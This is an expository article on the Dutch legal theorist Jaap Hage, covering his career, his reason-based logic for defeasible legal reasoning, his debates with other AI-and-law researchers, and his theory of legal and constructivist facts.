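# Jaap Hage: career and work in legal logic and jurisprudence

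## Career in Leiden and Maastricht, and place in AI and law

Jaap Hage (in full Jacob Cornelis Hage) is a Dutch legal theorist and emeritus professor of jurisprudence at Maastricht University. Jurisprudence is the theory and philosophy of law, and covers what law is, what its basic concepts mean and how legal reasoning works. Hage's work addresses three questions. The first is how a rule supports a conclusion about a particular case, which he took up in two books on legal logic, *Reasoning with Rules* (1997) and *Studies in Legal Logic* (2005). The second is what kind of facts legal facts are, such as the fact that someone owns a house, which he discussed most fully in *Foundations and Building Blocks of Law* (2018). The third is who, or what, can be liable for damage, which he took up in a 2017 article on autonomous computer programs. Much of his work on logic first appeared at the conferences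 and in the journal of AI and law, a small research field.

### AI and law, and the trouble with the syllogism

Researchers in AI and law model legal reasoning by computer and study the law governing intelligent systems. Their main meetings are ICAIL, the International Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Law, and JURIX, which the Dutch Foundation for Legal Knowledge Systems has organised every year since 1988. The programme of JURIX (1995) shows some of what researchers were building when Hage was most active in the field. It included talks on a simulation of the Dutch asylum procedure, a program to support contract negotiation, and neural networks for setting damages for pain and suffering, as well as a three-part tutorial on the Internet.

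A program that applies a statute needs an account of what it means to apply a rule. The textbook account is the syllogism: whoever steals acts unlawfully; Anna has stolen; therefore Anna has acted unlawfully. A programmer can write this in classical first-order predicate logic by treating the rule as a true general statement about everyone who steals. In ordinary cases, the program reaches the same result as a lawyer.

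Now suppose that Anna was starving after a flood and took bread from an abandoned shop. Hage uses a bare version of this case, food stolen in an emergency, in *Norms as functions and as individuals*, his 2024 reply to the legal theorist Maribel Narváez Mora. A court might well hold that Anna was permitted to take the bread, but in classical logic, adding the emergency to the premises does not remove the conclusion that she acted unlawfully. An argument is valid in classical logic if its conclusion is true in every logically possible world in which all the premises are true. An extra premise may rule out some of those worlds, but the conclusion is still true in the rest, so it still follows no matter how many facts about the flood are added. Logicians call a logic with this property monotonic.

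The natural fix is to write the exception into the rule, so that whoever steals, except in an emergency, acts unlawfully. This handles Anna's case, but the program must now establish that there was no emergency, and that no other listed exception applies, before it can classify any theft as unlawful. Judges hardly work this way. Hage emphasizes a different problem, that nobody can complete the list because nobody can foresee all the exceptions. Conclusions from legal rules are defeasible, meaning that they are justified for now but can be withdrawn when more information comes in. Logicians developed non-monotonic logics to model this kind of reasoning.

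A defender of classical logic may reply that Anna's case merely shows the general statement about thieves to be false, and that a reasoner should drop a premise found to be false. This reply is coherent, but it doesn't explain how the rule can hold for the next thief without settling the matter for Anna. That explanation is still needed because nobody infers from her case that theft is no longer prohibited.

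Hage also has a more basic objection, which does not depend on exceptions. The norm that drivers must carry a licence creates that duty rather than reporting one that drivers already had. If so, the norm is neither true nor false, and classical logic cannot use it as a premise, because it admits only premises that are true or false.

### From Leiden to Maastricht

Hage studied law and philosophy at Leiden University and worked at its law school from 1978 until 1989, according to his Maastricht University staff profile, *Prof Dr Jaap Hage (J.C.)*. He received his law degree in 1978, then completed his philosophy studies in 1983 and a doctorate in 1987 while holding junior posts in the law faculty, according to a biography on The Portobello Bookshop's *Who does What?* page, for a volume on European private law to which he contributed.

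Hage's doctoral thesis, *Feiten en betekenis* (Facts and meaning; Hage, 1987), was a work of philosophy more than of law. It is 292 pages long and written in Dutch, with a subtitle that translates as "a treatise on ontology and practical reason". Ontology is the study of what exists, and practical reason is the kind of thinking that ends in a view about what to do. The biographical note *Jaap Hage*, in the philosophy journal Argumenta, gives the subject as the normative meaning of facts. Maastricht University files the thesis under law and meta-ethics, the study of what moral judgements are and whether they can be true. The puzzle is how a plain fact, such as that a child has fallen into a canal, can bear directly on what a bystander ought to do, as it seems to. Hage continued to address this problem when he turned to logic. In his later vocabulary, a reason is a fact that counts for or against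 a conclusion without settling it alone.

In 1989 he moved to Maastricht, first to the computer science department, where he worked on a research project about user interfaces and software maintenance, according to the bookshop's biography. He joined the law school as an associate professor in 1991. He had already turned to AI and law by then, since the 1991 JURIX proceedings include his paper on reasoning with reasons.

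The evidence for the date of his professorship is thinner. The Portobello Bookshop gives 2006, which is consistent with other sources. Conference and thesis pages from 1995 and 1996 call him "Dr.", and the author's note to Hage (2013), *Juridical Acts and the Gap between Is and Ought*, lists him as holding the chair of jurisprudence by February 2013. He also headed the department of Foundations and Methods of Law, and a Maastricht University profile written in 2018 or later lists that post as current. In 2021, Argumentation's *Confirmed keynote speakers*, for a conference at Masaryk University, still listed him as holder of the chair, but the text seems to be copied word for word from the university's profile. Hage (2024) signed *How Law's Nature Influences Law's Logic* as emeritus. The staff list in Maastricht University's *Profiles* gives his title as emeritus professor in Foundations of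 Law and connects him with the Maastricht Law and Tech Lab.

Hage co-supervised Bart Verheij's doctorate, which was awarded at Maastricht on 5 December 1996, with the computer scientist Jaap van den Herik as supervisor. The thesis, *Rules, reasons, arguments* (Verheij, 1996), used formal methods to study argumentation and defeat. Its subject is close to that of Hage's own work in logic, and readers may confuse it with his *Reasoning with Rules*, which came out five days earlier, on 30 November 1996, with 1997 as its imprint year. Verheij lists John Pollock of the University of Arizona and Henry Prakken of the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam among the members of the assessment committee.

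Part of Hage's standing in the field comes from his work with Verheij, with whom he developed reason-based logic. Verheij went on to chair the programme of ICAIL 2013 and serve as president of the International Association for Artificial Intelligence and Law, according to his University of Groningen biography.

### Papers and posts in AI and law

dblp's *Jaap Hage* lists four ICAIL papers: one from 1993 that combined reasoning from rules and from earlier cases, one from 1995 on teleological reasoning (reasoning from the purposes that rules serve), one from 1997 with Verheij and Arno Lodder that tried out logical tools on tort law, and one from 2001 on formalising legal coherence. dblp's *5. ICAIL 1995* places the 1995 paper in the first session on argumentation, along with a paper by Prakken and Giovanni Sartor on legal language and legal argument. So Hage was one of several people working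 on legal argument at the time, and his proposals competed with others from the start.

At JURIX he was a more regular presence. The proceedings that JURIX lists contain ten papers with his name on them between 1991 and 2001, and they range more widely than the logic of rules. There is a model of legal reasoning as a dialogue (1992, with G.P.J. Span and Lodder), a design for an information network to help people who draft legislation (1993), and a formal reconstruction of reasoning by analogy (1994, with Verheij). Hage's titles from 2001 include the question *What to Expect from Legal Logic?*

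He also chaired the programme committee of the eighth JURIX conference, which the university, then the University of Limburg, hosted in Maastricht on 30 November and 1 December 1995. Its theme was the relation between legal knowledge-based systems and telecommunication. Hage, Bench-Capon and colleagues edited the proceedings, *Legal knowledge based systems* (1995). Hage's *Introduction. Papers from the Jurix '95 Conference* (1997) presented papers from the meeting in the journal *Artificial Intelligence and Law*. JURIX, which began as a Dutch conference, holds its 39th edition in Toulouse from 8 to 10 December 2026, with Hannes Westermann of Maastricht University as programme chair.

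The journal was Hage's main outlet for longer work. Between 1993 and 2017 it published fifteen items that he wrote or co-wrote, including book reviews and introductions. The longest, *A Theory of Legal Reasoning and a Logic to Match* (1996), is 75 pages long. His conference papers became less frequent after 2001, but his articles continued, including one on law and defeasibility in 2003 and a two-part model of juridical acts, such as making a contract or a will, in 2011. In 2017 he edited a special issue on machine law with Bartosz Brożek and Bipin Indurkhya, which included his article on the responsibility of autonomous agents. For two decades Hage had written mostly about how a computer might reason with the law, but this issue was about how the law should treat computers.

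### Teaching, and *Introduction to Law*

At Maastricht, Hage taught introductory and skills courses as well as legal philosophy and logic. The introductory teaching led to a textbook, *Introduction to Law* (Hage, Waltermann and Akkermans, 2017), which covers law in general rather than the law of one country. Its premise is that being a lawyer is more about being able to reason like one than about knowing particular sets of rules in detail. When the book discusses positive law, the law actually in force somewhere, it therefore starts with a question that a field of law has to answer, such as when two parties have a valid contract. It then gives the answers from the common law tradition, which began in England, and the civil law tradition of continental Europe, using the rules of particular countries as illustrations.

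This functional approach suits a faculty whose students will practise in different countries. It assumes that legal systems face much the same problems, so that one can compare their solutions on merit. Comparative lawyers have long debated that assumption.

The second edition has fifteen chapters, including separate ones on fields such as tort, tax and European law. In the opening chapter, *Sources of law*, Hage uses a short history of Western law from the Romans onwards to explain custom, legislation, judicial decisions and treaties. He ends with transnational law, which leaves national states a smaller role in making law.

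The book began as an in-house publication at Maastricht University, which issued a version in 2012 with Hage as editor. That version included a chapter of nearly forty pages, *Philosophy of law* (Hage and Seitter, 2012). A 2013 version, with Bram Akkermans as second editor, included *Elements of procedural law* (2013). Springer then published *Introduction to Law* (Hage and Akkermans, 2014). Antonia Waltermann joined Hage and Akkermans for the second edition of August 2017, which added the chapter on tax law and appears to be the latest. The Maastricht course *Introduction to Law and Legal Reasoning*, which recommends the book, has students design their own tax and identify the logical moves a court used to justify a well-known judgment.

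### The cognitive sciences, and recent work

Later in his career, Hage turned to the relation between law and the cognitive sciences. With Brożek and Vincent, he edited *Law and Mind* (2021), a survey of the subject for Cambridge University Press, and he and Brożek wrote its opening manifesto, *Between Law and the Cognitive Sciences*. They argue that lawyers ought to know what drives behaviour because law tries to steer it with rules. The standing objection is that science describes what people do while law prescribes what they should do, and that the second cannot be inferred from the first. Brożek and Hage reply that legal statements often presuppose facts. The statement that people can commit crimes only intentionally would be meaningless if they could not act intentionally. This example shows that findings about the mind could undermine a legal requirement, but it helps less with the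 harder question of which requirements the law should have when the presupposed facts hold. They present the manifesto more as a call for research than as a worked-out theory.

Hage has continued to publish since becoming emeritus, mostly on logic again. Hage (2025), in *Deontic logic for lawyers Concepts without formalism*, explains deontic logic, the logic of what ought to be done, without formulas. He divides such reasoning into three steps. In an example about Carol, the first step leads from the fact that she is driving a car to her duty to carry a licence, the second from that duty to what she legally ought to do, and the third from that to the verdict that her trip without a licence was unlawful.

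## Rules and reasons: how reason-based logic works

Hage deals with cases like Anna's by treating a rule such as "thieves are punishable" as an individual rather than a statement. Logicians use "individual" for any single thing that one can name and describe, such as a person or the number four. A parliament can make a rule and repeal it, and a lawyer can count the rules in a statute or argue about one of them. In Hage's example, rule X is valid law because the legislator made it and rules made by the legislator are valid law. Someone who applies rule X can then use that conclusion as a premise. The conclusion is a statement about the rule, so it can be true or false even though the rule itself cannot.

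The other half of the remedy is that applying a rule yields a reason for its conclusion. Hage, Verheij and Lodder proposed in *Reason Based Logic* (1993) that a rule is valid if and only if facts of the kind in its condition are reasons for facts of the kind in its conclusion. Anna's theft is then a reason for her being punishable, but whether she is punishable also depends on all the other reasons.

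They compared reasons with forces acting on a body. A law of nature lets a physicist compute one force on a stone, but the stone's path depends on all the forces acting on it. Likewise, a rule settles a matter only as far as one reason is concerned. A thief, for example, is punishable as far as being a thief is concerned. The comparison does not extend to how reasons are combined. A physicist can add all forces by one method because they have magnitudes and directions, but reasons have no common unit, so the logic needs separate information about how each conflict between them is resolved.

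In *Legal decision making as dialectical theory construction with argumentation schemes* (2001), Verheij disputed the claim that rules are individuals rather than facts. He agreed that lawyers argue about the properties of rules, but pointed out that they also argue about the properties of facts, such as whether it is just that a court acquitted someone. He also thought that "the rule that thieves are punishable is valid" has the same function in the logic as a conditional sentence would. This is a good objection to the view that rules can only be individuals, but it does not affect the idea that a rule yields only a reason, on which most of the logic's distinctive features depend.

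### The system of 1993

Reason-based logic extends first-order predicate logic. A rule has the form r: φ ⇒ λ, where r is its name, φ its condition and λ its conclusion. The conclusion must be a simple statement or the negation of one. The condition φ is a possible reason for a statement α if the conclusion is α, and a possible reason against α if the conclusion is ¬α (not α).

A theory is a triple (F, R, WR) of facts, rules and weighing results. A weighing result has the form (α, P, C, v), where P is the set of reasons for α, C is the set of reasons against α, and v is the outcome of weighing P against C, either positive or negative. Weighing results formalize weighing knowledge, which is information about which sets of reasons outweigh which others.

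To find out whether α follows, a reasoner first decides whether each rule that bears on α is applicable. In the 1993 paper, a rule is applicable if it yields a reason. A true condition is a reason for holding the rule applicable, and a false condition is a reason against. The conditions of the applicable rules then go into P or C. In the second stage, the reasoner looks for a weighing result with exactly those two sets. If its outcome is positive, α follows; if it is negative, ¬α follows.

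If all the reasons support the same conclusion, that conclusion follows by definition. A single unopposed reason is therefore enough, and the ordinary thief is punishable, just as in the syllogism. If there are reasons both for and against α and the theory contains no result for weighing them, neither α nor ¬α follows. In classical logic, two conditionals with opposite conclusions whose conditions are both met would produce a contradiction.

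Hage and colleagues illustrate this with three young offenders. Pat, who is sixteen, has shoplifted. Bob, seventeen, has injured someone in a fight. John, sixteen, was stealing from a shop when he injured a customer who tried to stop him. Stealing is a reason to punish, injuring is a reason to punish, and being a minor is a reason against. (In the story it is mainly their clean records that save Pat and Bob, but the formal version uses their age.)

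| Defendant | Reasons to punish | Reason against | Weighing result | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pat | stole | minor | negative | not punished |
| Bob | injured | minor | negative | not punished |
| John | stole, injured | minor | positive | punished |

A simpler system might rank the rules in pairs. Pat's case shows that the rule about minors outranks the rule about stealing, and Bob's case shows that it outranks the rule about injuring. But then it outranks both rules that oppose it in John's case, and John is not punished. No ranking of the three rules makes John punishable without also making Pat or Bob punishable. Adding a fourth rule, that anyone who both steals and injures is punishable, and ranking it above the rule about minors gives the right result. Reason-based logic leaves the three rules unchanged and puts the extra information in a weighing result.

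Reason-based logic handles exceptions in the same way. Because a rule has a name, another rule can refer to it. Hage and colleagues add a general rule that an exception to a rule is a reason against that rule's applicability, and they specify that the exception outweighs the fact that the rule's condition is true. In their example, the first rule is that an offence leads to punishment. There is an exception to that rule if the offence happened too long ago, and an exception to the exception if it was a war crime. So an old war crime is punished but an old theft is not, and the first rule doesn't have to be rewritten.

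The first stage, however, requires the theory to settle whether each relevant rule is applicable, which is why the example states that Pat injured nobody. Without that statement, the derivation would stop. This is close to the old problem of having to rule out every listed exception. The chapter *Reason-Based Logic* in Verheij's 1996 thesis mostly avoids this. In that version, a rule whose condition is true counts as applicable unless the theory implies that it is excluded, and the reasoner weighs only the reasons that the theory yields. This makes the logic non-monotonic.

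### How many weighings, and where they come from

John's case needed its own weighing result, and the number of such results grows quickly as reasons are added. With n reasons for a conclusion and m against it, every non-empty set of reasons for can conflict with every non-empty set of reasons against, which makes (2^n − 1)(2^m − 1) possible conflicts. Two reasons on one side and one on the other give 3 conflicts, which are the three cases in the table. Five on one side and four on the other give 31 × 15, or 465.

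The version in Verheij's thesis reduces this number. If some of the reasons for a conclusion outweigh all the reasons against it, the conclusion still follows when further reasons for it are added, and no new entry is needed. This assumes that adding a reason never weakens its own side. Two witness statements may each support a claim, but if they match word for word, a court may trust them less together than it would have trusted either one alone. The logic can deal with this only by counting the match as a reason against the claim or by excluding the rule that witnesses are to be believed.

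The count also matters less to a judge than to a programmer. The facts of a case fix the two sets of reasons, so the judge faces one conflict and needs one weighing result. Only someone writing a program to decide every future case has to consider all 465 conflicts.

Hage replies that weighing knowledge is ordinary knowledge, which one can argue for. The 1993 system took the results of weighing as given, so it did not allow such arguments, but its authors announced an extension that would. In later versions, "these reasons outweigh those" is a sentence like any other, and other premises can support it.

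In 2024 Hage explained the point with a caravan attached to the sewage system. Being a caravan is a reason why it is movable, and being attached to the sewer is a reason why it is immovable. The difference matters in law because, for example, only immovable goods can be mortgaged under a rule Hage uses elsewhere in the article. If a court has held such a caravan to be immovable, that decision is a reason why being attached to the sewer outweighs being a caravan on this question.

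If there is no such decision, and nobody can find another argument about the weights, Hage says that one has to introduce the weighing knowledge by "cutting the knot", which makes it an unfounded premise. So in the cases where lawyers most want guidance, the logic gives a judge little more than a clear record of where someone made a choice.

### Applicable rules that do not apply

In the 2024 article, Hage distinguishes between a rule being applicable and a rule applying, which lawyers often treat as the same. A rule is applicable to a case when it is valid and the facts satisfy its conditions. These include scope conditions, which the text of the rule may not mention. For example, a Belgian rule on mortgaging immovable goods most likely covers only goods in Belgium, and other rules are limited to certain periods or certain people. A rule applies when it attaches its conclusion to the case.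 A rule's applicability is a reason for it to apply, and this reason is decisive if there are no reasons against applying the rule. Such reasons may be that applying the rule would defeat its purpose, that the result would be unacceptable, or that the rule conflicts with another one. The prohibition of theft is thus applicable to Anna, but it does not apply to her if the emergency outweighs its applicability.

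The vocabulary has shifted since the 1990s. In the 1993 paper, an applicable rule yields a reason for its conclusion. In Verheij's thesis, an applicable rule yields a reason for applying it, and only a rule that applies yields a reason for its conclusion. In Hage's 2024 account, applying a rule attaches the conclusion itself rather than a reason for it, so reasons are weighed earlier, when deciding whether the rule should apply.

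The thesis treats applying a rule as an act that there can be reasons for and against. In its example, a couple driving to a picnic hear a reliable forecast of rain on the radio. They decide not to apply the rule that such forecasts are to be believed, because believing this one would spoil the trip. This is a bad way to find out about the weather, but the structure suits law better, where a judge can have good grounds for not applying a rule whose conditions are met.

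Hage also uses the distinction between applying and being applicable to explain analogy, where a rule applies to a case without being applicable to it. For example, a rule may forbid home owners to have a tree within two metres of a neighbour's garden. A tenant is not an owner, so the rule is not applicable to a tenant's tree, which is a reason not to apply it. But the tree bothers the neighbour just as much whoever owns the house, so the rule's purpose is a reason to apply it. If the second reason outweighs the first, the rule applies to the tenant.

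An argument *a fortiori* is a stronger version of the same step. If a rule allows pretrial detention for involuntary manslaughter, there is even more reason to allow it for intentional manslaughter, unless the law has separate rules for that offence. An argument *e contrario* supports the opposite conclusion when a rule's condition is not met. If a rule prescribes juvenile criminal law for suspects under sixteen, the fact that a suspect is older is arguably a reason not to use it. Classical logic does not explain well why lawyers sometimes reason by analogy from a rule and sometimes *e contrario*. Hage treats both as matters of weighing reasons, which is plausible, but the weights again still have to be determined.

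### Rules and principles

The American legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that only some legal standards work by weighing. He held that rules are all-or-nothing. If a rule makes a will invalid unless three witnesses have signed it, a will signed by only two is invalid, and there is nothing to weigh. A principle, such as "no one may profit from their own wrong", has weight and can be outweighed by another principle without ceasing to be law. Dworkin called this a logical distinction, but the Dutch legal theorist Arend Soeteman replied that he knew of no difference in logical structure between rules and principles.

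In *An Integrated View on Rules and Principles*, Verheij, Hage and van den Herik (1998) agreed with Soeteman that rules and principles have the same structure, but tried to explain the difference Dworkin had noticed between them. They argued that both have a condition and a conclusion, and both yield reasons, but they differ in how they affect other standards. A typical rule excludes every rule or principle that would interfere with it, so the reason it yields is unopposed and its conclusion seems to follow immediately, whereas a typical principle excludes no other standards. Most legal standards fall between these two types.

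Their example is a rule of Dutch civil law that the sale of a house does not end an existing lease. Two principles lie behind it. The first protects residents' enjoyment of their home, which is a reason to continue the lease. The second is that contracts bind only the parties to them, which counts against continuing it because the buyer never signed the lease. The legislator weighed both principles when making the rule. A judge who weighed them again would count the same considerations twice, so the rule, when it applies, replaces the principles. The idea comes from the legal philosopher Joseph Raz, who used the term "exclusionary reason" for a reason not to act on certain other reasons.

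Suppose the owner gives the house away. The rule mentions only sale, so it is not applicable and no longer excludes the two principles. Verheij and colleagues describe three routes to the conclusion that the tenant may stay. A judge can weigh the two principles directly, presumably with the same result as the legislator. A judge can also use them to justify a new rule about gifts, or treat them as reasons for applying the rule about sale even though its condition is not met. Hage takes the third route with the tree. All three lead to the same result here, but they commit the judge to different things, since a new rule about gifts will also govern later gifts.

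The account has a flaw that Prakken pointed out to them. Suppose a third principle, which the legislator did not consider, also bears on the sale. The rule still excludes the two principles behind it, so those two cannot be weighed against the third. They conceded that this is not always desirable.

Conflicts between rules are also harder to explain away than the paper suggests. Dworkin argued that two all-or-nothing rules with opposite conclusions cannot both be valid. Verheij and colleagues answer that rules yield only reasons, so no contradiction arises, and that a rule whose reason meets opposition was never a typical rule. But two typical rules in conflict would exclude each other. Verheij's thesis contains a theory in which two rules do this. The theory has two incompatible sets of conclusions, and the logic provides no way to choose between them, so the conflict Dworkin described seems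 to remain.

Hage did not always hold the single-structure view. Only a year or so earlier, he had represented rules and principles by different logical structures in *Reasoning with Rules*, the fullest statement of his logic.

### Prakken and Sartor's alternative

Prakken and Sartor started from arguments rather than reasons. In their system, a reasoner builds arguments out of rules, looks for counterarguments, and settles conflicts using priorities. For instance, a rule from a higher authority prevails over one from a lower authority. Prakken set out the approach in a 1997 book, and Verheij compared it with Hage's in a 2001 paper.

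Their rules are conditionals with names. They run in one direction only, so one cannot infer that a child is not a thief from the fact that the child is not punishable. The main weakness that Verheij found is that, in Prakken's system, an exception can directly defeat the step from "thief" to "punishable" only if the rule already contains a suitable clause, such as "assuming that there is no exception to this rule". An open-ended clause like this works, but real statutes do not have one in every rule, and without it an unforeseen exception, such as one created by new legislation, cannot defeat the step directly. Hage's rules allow for exceptions without such a clause.

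Verheij objected that Hage's logic makes simple arguments too complicated. "John is a thief, therefore John is punishable" becomes a series of steps: the rule is valid and its condition is satisfied; nothing excludes the rule, so it is applicable; it therefore ought to be applied if there are no other relevant reasons; and its conclusion then follows. Verheij argued that treating the short argument as an abbreviation of the long one means giving up on describing how lawyers actually argue. The objection has some force against the 1993 paper, which aimed to follow the valid steps of human reasoning as faithfully as possible.

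He also doubted that there is one correct logic of rules and reasons, and cited the many versions of reason-based logic as evidence. In the same paper he proposed DefLog, which has only two basic connectives, one for support and one for defeat, and is meant to express both the short argument and the long one.

The two older systems differ less in the effort they require than the figure of 465 suggests. A priority-based system needs a combined rule for John, and another for each further combination of reasons whose joint weight matters. Hage's approach works better when exceptions are unforeseen or the weights are disputed. Prakken and Sartor's system is easier to use for routine cases because it has fewer basic notions.

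### *Studies in Legal Logic* and the dialogue models

*Studies in Legal Logic* (2005) restates reason-based logic in one of its nine chapters and extends it in others. The most useful addition is a logic for comparing alternatives. Until then, reason-based logic had weighed the reasons for a conclusion against the reasons against it. But to decide which of two solutions is better, a court has to compare the reasons bearing on one with the reasons bearing on the other. Hage treats reasoning from earlier cases as a comparison of this kind, and in 2024 he still referred readers of the caravan example to the chapter on this logic. In another chapter, he considers when rules are consistent. Statements are consistent if they can all be true together, but this test does not work for rules, which are neither true nor false. Hage instead looks at whether the rules attach incompatible facts to the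 same possible case, taking account of exceptions that would prevent the conflict.

The book also returns to dialogue. The 1993 paper already contained a second version of reason-based logic as a two-player game, meant as the basis for a tutoring program. A player can claim, accept, question or withdraw a sentence, and whoever makes a claim has the burden of proving it. Each player has a list of commitments and may not question a sentence on it. Once both players have accepted a rule and the facts that satisfy its condition, the opponent can no longer simply question the rule's application, but has to give reasons against it.

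In the sample game, Bert claims that Ernie should go to prison for fifteen years. Ernie admits that he shot the deputy on purpose and, after Bert cites the Dutch Penal Code, accepts the rule on intentional killing. He then denies that the rule should be applied, because he was defending the sheriff against the deputy, and cites the section on defending others. Bert withdraws the claim. Hage and colleagues thought the game form suits two features of trials that are awkward to express as relations between premises and conclusions. One is the division of the burden of proof, and the other is that a court must sometimes disregard a good reason, such as evidence that the police obtained illegally.

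Hage, Ronald Leenes and Lodder went further in *Hard cases: a procedural approach*, an article from the same period. They argued that the outcome of a hard case, one on which lawyers can reasonably disagree, depends on the course of the procedure as well as on the law and facts from which the parties start. If they are right, a program that derives its answer from the statute and the facts alone cannot model such a case, however good its logic is.

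## What legal rules and legal facts are

In his logic, Hage assumes that a rule is a thing that a parliament can make and repeal. If so, rules must exist in some way, and so must the duties and property rights they create. Hage places them all in social reality, the part of the world that exists because people recognise it. His account starts with what a fact is.

A statement such as "it is raining" expresses a state of affairs, which Hage calls a fact if the statement is true. He sorts facts by whether they depend on minds and whether they are the same for everybody. It is an objective fact that Mount Everest is higher than the Vaalserberg, a hill in the Netherlands, because this does not depend on minds and is the same for everybody. Whether Mozart was a better composer than Brahms depends on the listener and differs between listeners, so it is subjective, and many people would not call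 it a fact. Social facts lie in between. French law, for example, depends on what people in France recognise as law. It is the same for everyone in France, including those who do not recognise it, but people in China have a different law.

In *Constructivist Facts as the Bridge Between Is and Ought*, Hage (2022) argues that objective facts are independent of what people believe, but not of language. Every fact is the fact that something is the case, so which facts are possible depends on which statements a language allows. This broad notion of a fact also lets him treat "Karl ought to walk" as stating a fact if it is true, just as "Karl walks" does.

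### What rules do

Rules attach facts to other facts. A rule of traffic law may classify cars as vehicles, so the fact that something is a car brings with it the fact that it is a vehicle. A constitutional rule gives Parliament the competence to create statutes. A rule of succession gives the king's oldest daughter the status of queen when he dies. The rule about red traffic lights gives drivers a duty to stop.

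Of these four rules, only the one about traffic lights can be said to prescribe behaviour, because the others do not require anyone to do anything. Even this rule prescribes behaviour only indirectly, by creating a duty. In another 2022 article, Hage therefore writes that, strictly speaking, no rules prescribe behaviour and all rules are in a sense constitutive, meaning that they help make the facts what they are. This is partly a choice of words, since most people would say that the traffic rule tells drivers to stop, but it lets him explain all four rules by the same mechanism.

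He also distinguishes between dynamic and static rules. A dynamic rule, such as the one about succession, attaches a new fact to an event. A static rule attaches one fact to another that exists at the same time, as when an institution has the competence to legislate because it is Parliament.

### The club's leader and its best trip

Hage explains the two kinds of social fact with an imaginary Maastricht Cycling Club. Hendrik is its leader if enough members recognise him as leader, which makes his leadership a conventional fact. To recognise him, members must do more than believe he is the leader. If they treated his proposal to take a break like anybody else's, he would not be leading them. They must also believe the others recognise him. If each member followed Hendrik but was surprised that the rest did too, he would not yet be the leader.

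The members must also regard leadership as something their recognition can settle. Suppose everybody in the early Middle Ages believed the Earth was flat and knew that everybody else believed it. The Earth would still not have been flat, even as a social fact, because people took its shape to be an objective matter.

Suppose the members vote unanimously that a ride to the castle gardens in Arcen was the best trip of the year. They may all be wrong. Perhaps they chose it for the weather, but on reflection would have preferred the trip with the most flat tyres, because it created the strongest ties between them. Which trip was best is a constructivist fact, meaning that it is determined by what the group rationally ought to recognise. According to Hage, the other trip was the best one all along if good reasons could be given for it, based on what the members already recognise and the objective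 facts, whether or not the members have changed their minds or anybody has put forward those reasons.

His more formal definition starts from the set F of objective facts and the set I of social facts the group initially recognises. A function ƒ rationally reconstructs these into a new set of social facts, ƒ(F ∪ I). A constructivist fact exists in the group if and only if it belongs to this new set and facts of its kind are, or ought to be, recognised there as constructivist. The function keeps a fact the group already recognises unless the group ought not to recognise it, and adds any fact the group ought to recognise. The result therefore depends on what the group ought to recognise, which Hage deliberately leaves open in the definition. In 2024 he suggested briefly that a rational reconstruction makes the group's beliefs and recognitions coherent.

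### When a legal rule exists

A customary rule exists if enough people are disposed to accept its consequences when they believe its conditions are met. A rule made by a legislator exists because another rule gives the legislator's products the status of rules, so it can exist even if people ignore it. Hage's example is the Dutch rule that pedestrians must wait at a red light. Many cross if there is no traffic or no police officer about, but they still have a duty to wait and are liable to punishment for crossing.

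Hage therefore separates three properties of a rule. It is source-valid if a competent body made it by the correct procedure. It is efficacious if people recognise its consequences. It has binding force if it attaches those consequences to the cases that fit it. The pedestrian rule is source-valid and binding but not very efficacious.

A rule normally binds because it is source-valid. If legal facts are constructivist, however, there can also be reasons for such a rule not to bind. A properly made statute might fail to bind because it is extremely unjust, as the German legal philosophers Gustav Radbruch and Robert Alexy argued, or because it systematically conflicts with a higher rule. An incidental conflict is only a reason not to apply the statute in the case where the conflict arises.

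### Are legal facts constructivist?

Hage gives four arguments that legal facts are not conventional. The first is that if they were, there would be no law wherever there was no consensus about it, so hard cases would be gaps in the law. But judges seldom assume that no law applies and that they must decide on moral or policy grounds alone. The second is that lawyers sometimes argue that a broad consensus about the law is mistaken, which would make no sense if the consensus determined what the law is.

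The third argument is about sources of law, such as statutes and treaties. Lawyers hold that a rule is valid because it comes from a recognised source. Hage says that on the conventional view, only recognition of the rule itself could make it valid, and the fact that it comes from a source would merely be interesting. The fourth argument is that lawyers debate whether a rule follows from the text of a source, and legal practice treats these debates as sensible.

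The argument from sources is the weakest. Legal positivists hold that what the law is depends on social facts rather than on its merits, and many can accept that sources matter. They can say that officials share a convention that whatever Parliament enacts is law, which makes a statute valid because of its source even if hardly anybody has heard of it. Hage's 2022 classification allows for this, since it includes facts that follow from created rules and are not constructivist. The same reply weakens the argument from gaps, because a consensus about sources can produce much law without a consensus about each case.

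The English legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, a positivist, held that judges have discretion in the hard cases that remain and make new law. They may still write as if they had found it, since a losing party will more readily accept a decision that appears to follow from existing law. If so, the way judges write is poor evidence that the law already contained an answer.

Hage conceded part of this in *Conceptual Tools for Legislators Part 2* (2013). He discussed the prosecution of the Dutch politician Geert Wilders for hate speech against Muslims. One question was whether hate speech against Islam counts as hate speech against Muslims. Hage thought it unlikely that the court had merely discovered an existing fact that Wilders was not punishable. The rules indicated which reasons were good but did not produce the outcome by themselves. This is hard to reconcile with his later view that the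 mere possibility of giving good reasons is enough to make a constructivist fact exist. On that view, before the trial there was already a fact about whether Wilders was punishable, unless the reasons on both sides were evenly matched.

Hage argues, reasonably, that the practice of officials can help show what law is. Law is a social matter, so how officials treat it helps determine what kind of fact it is, whereas their agreement could not make the Earth flat. He says that their views are decisive on this point. Yet he also holds that whether legal facts are constructivist is itself a constructivist fact, so a consensus among officials could be mistaken here too. In a note, he accepts that his argument from practice therefore establishes its conclusion only prima facie, until somebody produces better reasons. Positivists can offer Hart's account of discretion as such a reason.

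Hage also doubts that an objective standard of rationality exists, because logicians have developed so many competing systems over the past seventy years or so. He assumes instead that rationality is itself constructivist. Social conventions provide the first standards, and people may debate these using standards that are also open to debate.

Such a standard can settle many questions, since whatever a group already recognises stands unless there are reasons against it. It settles which trip is best if the members all care most about the ties between them. But if half of them care most about the weather, and each half has a coherent view of what makes a trip good, it is unclear what would make one reconstruction right. Hage attributes to Dworkin the claim that there is always an answer. Hage himself says only that gaps would be occasional if they occurred at all. That estimate needs support,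 because the argument from gaps depends on it.

### Selling a house

People can also change legal facts on purpose. A juridical act is an act that someone performs to bring about legal consequences, and the law attaches those consequences to it because the person intended them. A driver who causes an accident in order to become liable for the damage has not performed a juridical act, because the driver would have been liable even without that intention.

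*A model of juridical acts* (2011) analyses juridical acts as intentional changes in the world of law, which consists of what exists through the application of legal rules. The model was meant as a starting point for computer systems that deal with these acts. Its first part covers the entities, facts and rules in that world, and its second covers how juridical acts work, including who may perform them, what form they must take and how one person can represent another. An earlier model by Hage and Verheij (1999) treated the law as a system of connected states of affairs that changes in response to events.

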